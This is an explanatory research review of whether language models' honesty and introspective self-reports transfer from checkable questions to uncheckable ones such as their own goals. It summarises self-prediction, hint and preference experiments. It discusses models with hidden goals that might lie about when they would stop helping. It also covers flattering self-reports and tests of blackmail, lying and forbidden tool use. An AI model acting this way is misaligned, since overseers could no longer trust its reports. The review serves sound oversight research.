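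If the withheld category covers ordinary text and the target covers cases where the text's usual signals mislead, excellent scores on the first are little evidence of accuracy on the second. When the question is about one neuron's value, the fact is definite, the model has no motive to lie, and earlier training is unlikely to have supplied an answer. Lack of access may not be the obstacle either. When training included overwritten values, the reports followed those values much better, especially for neurons in the middle layers, though this training could also alter the network where the neuron sits.

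A report that doesn't change when researchers change the internal value therefore reveals this failure. They also have to test values that arise naturally, because a model that reports only inserted ones may just be detecting something abnormal. Neither test is yet possible for a goal that nobody has located inside the network, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that changing one neuron may not be meaningful if a feature is spread over many. Success on one kind of self-report does not guarantee that another kind works the same way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ability to notice that someone else had written part of its reply depended most on an earlier layer than its other introspective abilities did.

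A withheld category must put the model under the same pressure as the question it stands for. Suppose the withheld category consists of questions about whether a reply will run over 100 words. The target question uses the same wording and prompts, and differs only in that the model is first told that developers will retrain any model that says yes. If the replies stay the same length but the model reports "no" more often, the pressure has affected its reports.

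Models may lean towards flattering answers even without a threat. On measures where a high rate would be harmful, Blandfort and Pawar found that models reported a rate for themselves 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general. They found no such shift on a measure of demographic bias where neither direction was flattering. The models could sincerely believe their flattering answers. Experimenters can remove a threat they introduced, but not a motive that comes from a goal the model is hiding.

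**Earlier training.** Suppose developers give a model a web browser and a chess program, and list both in its instructions. Its earlier training included thousands of replies denying that it could use the internet, and none about chess. The model now correctly reports the chess program but denies having the browser. It gains nothing by denying this, and without the trained denial it could read both answers from its instructions in the same way.

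Experimenters can remove the browser and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model is probably giving a stock reply. They can also compare versions of a model with different training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. Perez and Long suggest estimating how a self-report would change if particular documents were missing from the training data. If a model's answers about its desires turned out to depend on science fiction about AI, they would be poor evidence of introspection.

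### Four successes out of four

Now suppose an experiment withholds four categories and honesty spreads to all of them. How confident should anyone be about a fifth? The usual starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe as the oldest Bayesian account of such reasoning after that of Bayes himself. For r successes in m trials, it gives:

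probability of success on the next trial = (r + 1) ÷ (m + 2)

After four successes in four trials, the rule gives a probability of 5/6, or about 83%, that the next trial will succeed. As Zabell (1989) explains, the rule assumes that the trials are independent and that, beforehand, every underlying success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the rate is p, the chance of four successes in a row is p⁴, which averages 1/5 over all values of p. The chance of five in a row is p⁵, which averages 1/6. Dividing 1/6 by 1/5 gives 5/6.

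Even on these assumptions, this is weak evidence, because there is still a 5% chance that the underlying rate is below 55%. With so few trials, the estimate also depends heavily on the starting assumption. The rule treats people as if they had already seen one success and one failure. Someone more doubtful, who started from one success and three failures, would end up at 5/8, or about 63%. The trials are also not really independent if researchers rotate the withheld category, since any two of the four models then share two of their three training categories.

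A more basic objection is that the rule applies only if the fifth category is exchangeable with the other four. Categories are exchangeable if swapping their labels makes no difference to how likely any pattern of results is. To treat these five as exchangeable, a person would have to think, before seeing the results, that "honesty spreads everywhere except to questions about goals" is exactly as likely as "honesty spreads everywhere except to questions about pushback", and hardly anyone would. Researchers chose the other four categories because they could check them. They can't check goals, which is why they are interested in them, and the reasons goals are hard to check may also affect how honestly models report them.

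A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that goals are exchangeable with the checkable categories and, if they are not, a 20% chance that honesty spreads to them. After four successes, the overall probability is:

0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.52

With 100 successes out of 100, the fraction 5/6 becomes 101/102, but the total rises only to about 0.60. Further successes cannot raise the total above 0.60 unless they also change the person's mind about whether goals belong with the other categories.

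*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) reviews partial exchangeability, a weaker assumption for data that fall into groups. Items are interchangeable within a group but not necessarily between groups. This describes checkable and uncheckable categories better, but there are no results for the uncheckable ones, so any prediction about them still rests on an assumption about how the two groups are related.

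### Larger and larger distances

One reply is that a tally leaves out the most useful information, which is how far each category is from the training. Perez and Long would already give more weight to success on a distant category. Suppose one method recovers 80%, 78% and 75% of the possible gain on three increasingly distant categories, while another recovers 80%, 55% and 25%. If any gain counts as success, both methods succeed on all three, but the first looks much more likely to work on an even more distant category.

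This is a good reason to choose varied withheld categories and report the score for each. Extending the trend to goals also assumes that there is no sudden drop beyond the last measured point and that goals belong on the same scale. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano acknowledged that ordinary divisions of knowledge might be a poor guide to the division between questions people can and cannot answer. For anyone worried about this, he suggested tests on technical language that most bilingual people could not translate. He also hoped experiments would show what makes honesty generalise, so that researchers could judge whether uncheckable questions are special in that respect.

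Difficulty for human checkers is a natural scale for translation, but not such a natural one for self-reports. A very long text is harder to check than a short one, and more effort helps. A question about goals may be uncheckable because nobody has agreed what would settle it, in which case it does not lie further along the scale of effort. "Distance" could also mean several other things:

| Kind of distance | A short step | A long step |
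|---|---|---|
| Topic | From history exams to chemistry exams | From exam scores to the model's aims |
| Format | From a yes-or-no answer to a percentage | From predicting one reply to describing a general tendency |
| Source of the fact | From one sampled behaviour to another | From a sampled behaviour to a habit that researchers trained in |
| Pressure to conceal | From reply length to choice of file format | From reply length to breaking a rule |

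In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, a change of format was enough to stop the benefits of training from transferring. Training on overall rates improved a model's direct reports of such rates but not its forecasts when it saw the actual test questions. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies.

Intuitions about which questions are close can also be wrong. To a human reader, a question about one neuron looks almost identical to a question about another. Yet in Tang and colleagues' study, neuron reports did not generalise to new neurons in the same layer, even after training on 100 others. They did generalise, with some loss, to texts several times longer than those used in training.

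Some experiments test generalisation across several large differences at once. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit factual errors on 385 simple exam-style questions, with the aim of getting them to reveal hidden objectives. The training and the target differ greatly in both topic and pressure to conceal. Success would be impressive, but a failure would not show which difference was responsible. Identifying the cause would require changing one thing at a time, which takes more experiments.

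No accepted measure combines these kinds of distance. Researchers could define the distance between two categories by how badly honesty training on one transfers to the other. But they would then have to check reports about goals to find out how far away goals are, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

Drug regulators face a similar problem when they use results from adults to approve medicines for children. ICH, an international body that harmonises drug regulation, asks in its guideline for separate assessments of how similar the disease, the drug's pharmacology and the response to treatment are in the two groups, rather than a single measure of distance. Regulators can measure a drug's concentration in a child's blood before they know whether it works. Researchers studying a model's goals can vary the stakes and search the training data for stock answers, but they have no comparable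 measurement for whether the model has a definite goal or has access to it.

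## Withheld facts about what the model would do

A model's reports about its own behaviour are the easiest of its self-reports to check, which also makes them less useful in themselves. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) concede in *Looking Inward* that anyone who wants to know how a model would answer one of their prompts can run the prompt. Such predictions matter because they might serve as a proxy for reports that nobody can check this way.

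### The two-model test

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions about itself draw on anything beyond its training data. They recorded how one model answered a large set of prompts and trained it to predict properties of those answers. They then trained a second model on the same record, with the same number of examples, and asked both to predict the first model's answers to new prompts. If neither model has any relevant information beyond the record, the first should have no consistent advantage.

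The prompts were requests for things like the next words of a Wikipedia sentence, the next animal in a list, or a choice between two business decisions. Without writing out any reasoning, the models had to say what the second character of their answer would be, or whether the answer would favour the more wealth-seeking option. The questions were about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just respond to the prompt.

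Training used 30,000 examples from six datasets, and testing used six other datasets. The properties were the same in both, so the researchers withheld the subject matter but not the kind of question. For example, they trained a model on the second character of Wikipedia continuations and tested it on the second character of animal names.

Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on GPT-4o's behaviour, predicted GPT-4o with only 36.6% accuracy. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage. A shortage of examples does not explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model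 in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points. All these models are now well out of date.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour that the model had learned to predict. They fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. This also changed its answers to prompts outside that set. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model reciting a memorised record would have favoured the old answers, but GPT-4o's predictions were still wrong in nearly two out of three cases.

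The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in later ones. A model writes a long text over many passes through the network, and it probably cannot simulate them all in one. This would explain why models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a main character in their story, or the length of their reply.

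A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without doing better than another model trained on its record. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, scored 76.5%. On a broader test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, the trained models improved on one task that resembled the training but not consistently on the rest. They were also no better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

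### What the advantage shows

A model might predict itself well only because it resembles itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models that had no training in self-prediction. They took pairs of sentences that differed in one word, measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, and asked the model which was better English. The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities. But a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point, so the test found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own knowledge.

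This does not refute the two-model test, because fine-tuning might create an ability that the untrained models lacked. But Llama and GPT-4o are much less alike than two copies of one model, so similarity could account for at least part of the advantage Binder and colleagues found.

Self-simulation would also be a limited kind of self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that it meets the condition of privileged access without requiring the model to represent anything about its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, but attributes this to having the same learned concepts available rather than to any awareness of how they process information. A model can simulate its answer to a given prompt because it has the prompt, but a question like "What are you trying to achieve?" gives it no particular situation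 to simulate.

Similar tests on what caused an answer have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a consistent one.

### Self-descriptions that fit other models equally well

Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies instead of single answers. They measured how often models did something under various conditions, such as giving way to pushback in each of 57 exam subjects, and asked the models to forecast those rates. They tested twelve configurations. Six were small and medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low.

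The table gives the correlations between forecast and measured rates on the held-out data. The models received only a description of the situation for the first column of results, and the exact test questions for the other columns.

| Behaviour | About itself, from a description | About itself, with the questions | About AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
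| Demographic bias in decisions such as loans | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Giving way to pushback | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Breaking airline policy for an insistent customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
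| Handing that customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mean over all models and tests | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The last two columns show the generic controls, which on average did at least as well as the models' forecasts about themselves. The individual figures are less reliable than the means because they come from few conditions, only seven for the two airline tests.

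Noise in the measured rates also limits how high a correlation can be. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, the noise ceiling, by simulating pairs of repeated measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between them. For example, if two rounds of measurement would correlate at 0.64, even a perfect forecaster could expect a correlation of only 0.8. They dropped any case with a ceiling below about 0.71. In the remaining cases, models that saw the exact questions typically reached 27% of the ceiling when forecasting their own behaviour.

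A forecast can reveal self-knowledge only where models differ. To estimate how much they differ, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's rates with the average of the others:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average ÷ noise ceiling)²

With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, the share would be 1 − (0.6/0.8)², or about 44%. In the data it ranged from about 4% for exam accuracy to about 97% for breaking airline policy. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so a model that describes AI in general will also describe itself quite well, and the lack of a self-specific advantage on that test means little. The same result is more informative on the airline test, where much more of the behaviour was specific to each model. Even there, the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee.

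The researchers also scored each model's forecasts against every other model's behaviour. The forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with that of the others. After accounting for the other models' average behaviour, forecasts made with the questions in view still correlated weakly, at 0.12, with the model's own behaviour. This could reflect slight self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the questions in a way that the other models' average does not capture.

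Asking about the model itself did change the level of the forecasts. The flattering shift of 0.15 mentioned earlier came from models that saw only a description, and it fell to 0.09 when models saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, models that saw only the description forecast rates 0.07 higher for themselves than for AI agents in general.

A flattering shift doesn't always make a forecast worse. On the exam that offered extra points for a wrong answer, models' forecasts from a description of how often they themselves would take the points averaged only 0.02 below the true rate, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 0.31 too high. But the forecasts about themselves were no better at predicting the subjects in which they would take the points.

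The wording of the question seems to cause some of the shift. "Would you" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about a typical AI assistant invites an estimate. Spelling out the misconduct also strengthened the denial. In development tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast rate for choosing the wrong answer that earned more points fell from 0.75 to zero when the question described the behaviour in those terms.

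Frontier models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate than those of smaller models. On the four tests suitable for comparison, their correlation with the models' behaviour was only 0.02 higher, with a margin of error wide enough to allow a modest improvement. On the blackmail test, running a model on newly written scenarios predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.56, better than any way of asking the model.

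### Training changes the answer

Nobody had trained the models in these results to know their own tendencies, so Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four open models on records of the models' own behaviour. They used yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, separate from the nine tests. For some questions the answer that affirms a behaviour is "yes", and for others it is "no". The models had to predict how much more often they affirm a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes". This gap varies widely between models, so general knowledge of AI helps little in predicting it. Each training example showed a few questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 similar questions the model would answer "yes" to, with the measured number as the correct reply.

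Training raised the correlation between forecast and measured gaps on 40 held-out categories, from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But it also changed the models' answers to the yes-or-no questions. Researchers can measure the behaviour again and retrain, but retraining may change the behaviour again. The process ends only if it reaches a fixed point, where training on the latest measurements leaves the measured behaviour unchanged.

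Gemma changed little and came close to a fixed point in one round. Qwen2.5-72B changed more, and its forecasts correlated better with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Llama-3.3-70B changed the most. Blandfort and Pawar say it partly describes the model it used to be, but in their results table its forecasts correlate better with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74). So the evidence that behaviour changes is stronger than the evidence that self-reports lag behind the change.

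Under some conditions, a model's self-reports can track changes in its behaviour during training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if someone altered part of the prompt, such as by removing a hint. The labels came from the model's behaviour before training, and a penalty discouraged that behaviour from changing, though it still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the model's reports matched the new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks. Without the penalty, they fitted the old behaviour better. These reports were about what affected a single answer, so the method may not work for general tendencies.

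### From single answers to general tendencies

In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, better self-prediction did not generalise broadly to the nine original tests. After Gemma was trained on rates, the correlation for its reports from a description rose from 0.00 to 0.41 on demographic bias, though about 0.12 of that gain came from its behaviour becoming more like that of other models. The correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34 on pushback and hardly changed on exam accuracy.

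The researchers also trained models the way Binder and colleagues did, using 30,000 questions, each about the model's response to a single prompt. They then tested whether this training improved the models' reports about their general tendencies.

| Model | Accuracy about single answers, before and after | Correlation for general tendencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
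| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

If single answers are the trained category and general tendencies are the withheld one, there was almost no transfer. Calculating transfer recovered would also require the score after training directly on the nine tests, which these figures don't include.

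Blandfort and Pawar attribute this to the difference noted earlier, that one pass through the network contains a single answer but not a rate across situations. If so, training on rates can only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, which will not help with other types.

The explanation also fits the earlier failures with film reviews and stories, but it remains a hypothesis. The good results on the 40 held-out categories count somewhat against it, because a model that had only memorised a number for each category would have had no number for the held-out ones. Perhaps the models learned a rule that works for similar yes-or-no questions but not for the nine tests. Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking a model about each test question separately, averaging its replies, and comparing the average with its forecast when it sees all the questions at once. If combining many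 situations is the obstacle, the average should be more accurate. Researchers could also look inside an open model for a representation of its own rates.

Zeng and colleagues had more success with transfer. They used reinforcement learning on examples from about 100 datasets, which improved self-prediction in three model families and helped somewhat on tasks not used in training. But the questions in their benchmark all concern particular prompts, so they did not test transfer from single answers to general tendencies. They also found no consistent evidence that the gains came from privileged access.

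### Self-prediction without training for it

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) notes that common training methods never reward a model for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Me, Myself, and π* that this ability still develops as a by-product of training. They gave models four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their own answer and predicting their choice in an ethical dilemma. Without any fine-tuning, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

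For the dilemmas, the researchers let each model reason at length ten times and recorded how strongly it favoured each option. They then asked it, without reasoning, to forecast that result and, separately, to give its immediate choice. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. This is more impressive than predicting one word, because the model had not yet produced the reasoning behind its decision.

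However, the request for a forecast might have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a different model, Qwen3-32B, and found that the forecasting prompt spread its attention more widely over the text. They suggest that this produces a broader analysis, as written reasoning would. If so, the model may have reached a better-considered answer without knowing anything about its own habits. Asking how a careful AI assistant would decide after long reflection would help to distinguish self-knowledge from more careful thinking, but the study had no such control. It compared models only with other models and did not correct for similarity between them.

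Another experiment tried to show how self-prediction could arise. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with words assigned at random from a list of 50. The model could then often say what its first or second word would be, without training on questions about itself. But the researchers restricted its answers to the 50 words. A model that ignored the question and produced the word it had learned for the prompt would also be correct. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking about properties of the response.

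Naphade and colleagues provide some evidence that models can predict their own behaviour without special training. In their tasks, models predict a word or a choice in a given situation, so this evidence is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models know little about their own general tendencies.

### Dispositions and goals

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations. If training on some behaviours improved a model's forecasts of withheld rates, and generic controls did not improve as much, that would be evidence that the model could report its dispositions more widely. Success at predicting single answers is much weaker evidence, because the experiments have not shown that it leads to success at reporting dispositions.

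A model's statement about its disposition may sound truthful but be too general to be useful. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that agents built on three models declared a strong commitment to following their rules in every run, then failed to comply in about 3% to 6% of runs. The declarations did not help predict which runs would fail, though asking about the specific situation might have worked better. People show a similar gap between statements and behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites studies in which professional ethicists behaved no better than their peers by most accounts, and returned library books less often.

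Whether reports about dispositions can substitute for reports about goals depends on what a goal is. On one view, for a model to aim to help its users is just for it to help them across a wide enough range of situations, including those where helping means telling them something they don't want to hear. A model that aims at approval would act differently in those situations. On this view, a question about goals is a question about many behaviours at once, so accurate reports of withheld dispositions would bear directly on it. But answering such a question requires the kind of self-report that did worst in Blandfort and Pawar's tests.

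On another view, a goal is an internal state that helps cause behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour in every situation researchers can stage. A model whose goal is to help people and a model that helps only until it can do something else could then make identical and equally accurate predictions about all of those situations. Their predictions should differ for the situation where the second model would stop helping, but that model has a reason to lie about it. A model usually has no such reason to lie about second characters or exam scores, so honest answers about those are little evidence that it would be honest about when it would stop helping.

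## Withheld facts about what caused an answer

A model might correctly predict that it will recommend a certain loan without being able to tell which of the loan's terms led to the recommendation. Of the self-reports that researchers can check, those about causes are most like reports about reasoning, because both answer the question "Why did you say that?" To check the answer, researchers narrow the question to whether a particular part of the prompt, or a particular preference the model has, affected what it said.

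### Establishing a cause

As in the earlier examples, researchers establish a cause by changing one thing in the prompt and running the model many times with and without the change. In an example from *Would this change your answer?*, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, and in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

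Further edits helped rule out other explanations. Gemma made the mistake just as often when given the function alone, so the surrounding code was not the cause. It still made the mistake 73% of the time when a comment in the code explained what the two inputs did. With the names "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%. Names that suggest a range therefore probably led the model to assume one.

In most earlier experiments, researchers planted the cause of an answer themselves. They added a hint to an exam question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and compared the model's answers with and without it. This gives clear evidence of whether the hint changed the answer, but the researchers know in advance both the cause and the behaviour to look for, and a model trained on such cases may learn only about hints. *Would this change your answer?* cites a training method by Hase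 and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on hint questions but only 2 on a more general set.

### Preferences instilled at random

Some causes of an answer lie in the model itself, such as how much weight it gives to price when choosing between two products. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained such preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and asked the models to report them.

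They invented 100 decision-makers, each named after a character and each choosing one kind of thing. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and +100 and scored each option:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each *a* is the option's value on one attribute, rescaled so that square metres and decibels are comparable, and each *w* is the weight on that attribute. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score. A Macbeth with a strongly negative weight on floor area would usually choose the smaller flat. The experiment then went as follows:

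1. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, or 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appeared in the training text.
2. They gave the models 50 new choices for each decision-maker and inferred from the results which weights the models were using. These had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.
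4. They trained the models to give correct reports for half of the decision-makers, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.
5. They introduced 100 new decision-makers for whom they had instilled no weights, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. They inferred the models' own weights from 100 choices for each, and compared these with the models' reports before and after training on reports about the original 100.

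The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

| Weights reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled, before any training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled, for decision-makers left out of the report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

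The models' own weights are a true withheld category. The training supervisor had answers only for weights that the researchers had chosen, so a model that had only learned to recite those answers would have had no answer to recite for Jean Valjean. GPT-4o's gain on its own weights (0.25) was also no smaller than its gain on the instilled ones (0.20), although it had seen twice as many example reports by the time the gain on its own weights was measured.

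The test still closely resembled the training. The format stayed the same, and Plunkett and colleagues only tested reports about weighing attributes. Random weights prevented the models from guessing the instilled preferences, and the original models' reports barely correlated with those preferences (0.10 and −0.01). But nothing prevented guessing in the last step. A model probably prefers cheap cereal for the same reasons most shoppers do, so a second model could report the first model's weights without knowing anything about the first. The training may also have raised the correlation without adding self-knowledge, by teaching the models to use the scale properly, for instance to give noise a negative weight when they preferred quiet.

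Stored knowledge is another possible explanation. When a model learns to choose as Macbeth would, it might also store a fact, roughly "Macbeth dislikes large flats", and use it to answer questions about the weights. The report would be accurate because the same training produced both the fact and the choices, even if the process behind the choices played no part in the report. If later training changed the choices but not the stored fact, the report would become false. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* credits them with strong controls against inferring the weights from the prompt, but notes that stored self-knowledge remains possible.

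### Causes found in ordinary conversations

The investigation of Gemma's mistake came from CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for causes nobody planted. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and a second AI model picks out unexpected behaviour in the responses. The second model then tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. Each edit can be turned into a yes-or-no claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the rest. The false claims are plausible because the second model chose those edits as possible causes.

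The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Claude Opus investigated the smaller model, so that model might have learned from Opus's judgement. To rule this out, the researchers had the larger model investigate itself.

They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. Some hints suggested an answer to an exam question, and others gave the user's own opinion on whether someone in a Reddit post had behaved badly. In every test case the model had given the answer that the hint favoured. The hint had changed the answer in half of the cases, and in the other half the model would have given that answer anyway, so the model could not tell which had happened by noticing that its answer matched the hint. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" when asked whether removing the hint would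 change its answer.

| Model and type of hint | "Yes" when the hint had changed the answer, before and after training | "Yes" when it had not, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

The smaller model had been saying "yes" to almost everything and learned when to say "no". Its accuracy on opinions rose from 50% to about 86%. The larger model had been saying "no" to almost everything and still said "yes" too rarely, though the probabilities it gave to "yes" separated the cases where "yes" was correct from those where "no" was correct better than its answers did. Both models also improved on new claims from the pipeline, including claims about conversations staged by an automated auditing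 tool.

This is better evidence of transfer than a change from one hint format to another, because the training behaviours were varied and the researchers had not built them around hints. But in both training and testing, the models answered the same type of question, which was whether a given edit would matter.

Results were much weaker when the models had to find the cause themselves. The researchers used reports from the same investigations to train other copies of the two models to write full explanations. They then asked, "Why did you answer X?" and counted an explanation as correct if it blamed the hint when the hint had changed the answer and did not blame it otherwise. Accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for the larger model, while the smaller one did not improve. After training, the smaller model blamed the user's opinion in 84% of cases where that opinion had changed the answer and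 in 82% of cases where it had not.

The researchers gave explanations of other behaviour to separate AI models that had to predict the effects of prompt edits. Explanations from the trained models helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate, because these explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The trained models seem to find it much easier to recognise a cause that someone else has named than to find one among everything that might have mattered. Overseers would most need open-ended explanations, since these could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test.

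### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

To test for privileged access, the researchers used the two-model design described earlier. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then trained both on the same claims about Llama. Neither model made better predictions about itself than the other model made about it. Claude Opus 4.8, with no training on these claims, did about as well from reading the conversations. The trained models had learned something useful about the effects of edits, but these results can be explained without self-knowledge.

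*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports the opposite result for the same pair of models. On the input-removal task mentioned earlier, which used exam questions with hints, a model trained to explain itself generally did better than another model trained to explain the first.

Another task in the same work may help explain such an advantage. Models described the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76, two close relatives (Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions) both scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. So models benefited from being similar to the target, but the target had no further advantage over its relatives. Some of the less similar models' difficulty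 was technical, because they received the features in a format foreign to them. A better conversion raised the score of the larger Llama-3.1-70B from 64 to 74. This problem cannot explain the advantage with hints, because every model simply reads text in that task.

*Would this change your answer?* suggests two reasons for the conflict. Advantages of this kind may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none with hints when they compared GPT-4o and a Llama model. Or the amount of training may matter. A model first has to learn the general pattern of which edits affect the target, and an outsider can learn this just as well. With a single type of hint the pattern is simple, so the model might soon start using any private information it has. With thousands of different behaviours, both models could still be learning the pattern when training ends. If so, more data should eventually produce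 a gap between them.

A newer experiment did find a large gap. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes adding a separate role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant but answers questions about it in the third person. The researchers first trained it to predict what the assistant would do and to identify hidden instructions from the assistant's replies. They later added questions about prompt edits, generated with CHIVE.

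They tested the observer on forms of misconduct that the training had not covered. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method scores a random case with the behaviour higher than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data. Its gains over other methods were largest on two tests that directly concern causes: whether a user's stated view had shifted the assistant's moral judgement, and whether irrelevant information about values had shifted its numerical estimates.

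Questions about prompt edits probably contributed little to this result, since the first stage of training alone gave 0.904. The gap between the observer and the outsiders is also hard to interpret. A different outside model, with no special training, scored 0.828 just from reading the conversations. The trained outsiders did much worse, which suggests that their training worked poorly and that lack of access to the assistant's internals may explain only part of the gap. The observer scored about 0.08 higher than the untrained model. Some of that advantage may well come from shared weights, but the experiment covered only one model, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the observer reports internal states or has just learned to model the assistant's behaviour.

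### Altered internal states

Researchers can also create a cause inside the network by adding a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as the ocean, while the model is running. They ask the model whether it detected the change. They know the correct answer because they made the change, but a yes-or-no question can mislead because, in small models, the added activity makes "yes" more likely whatever the question is.

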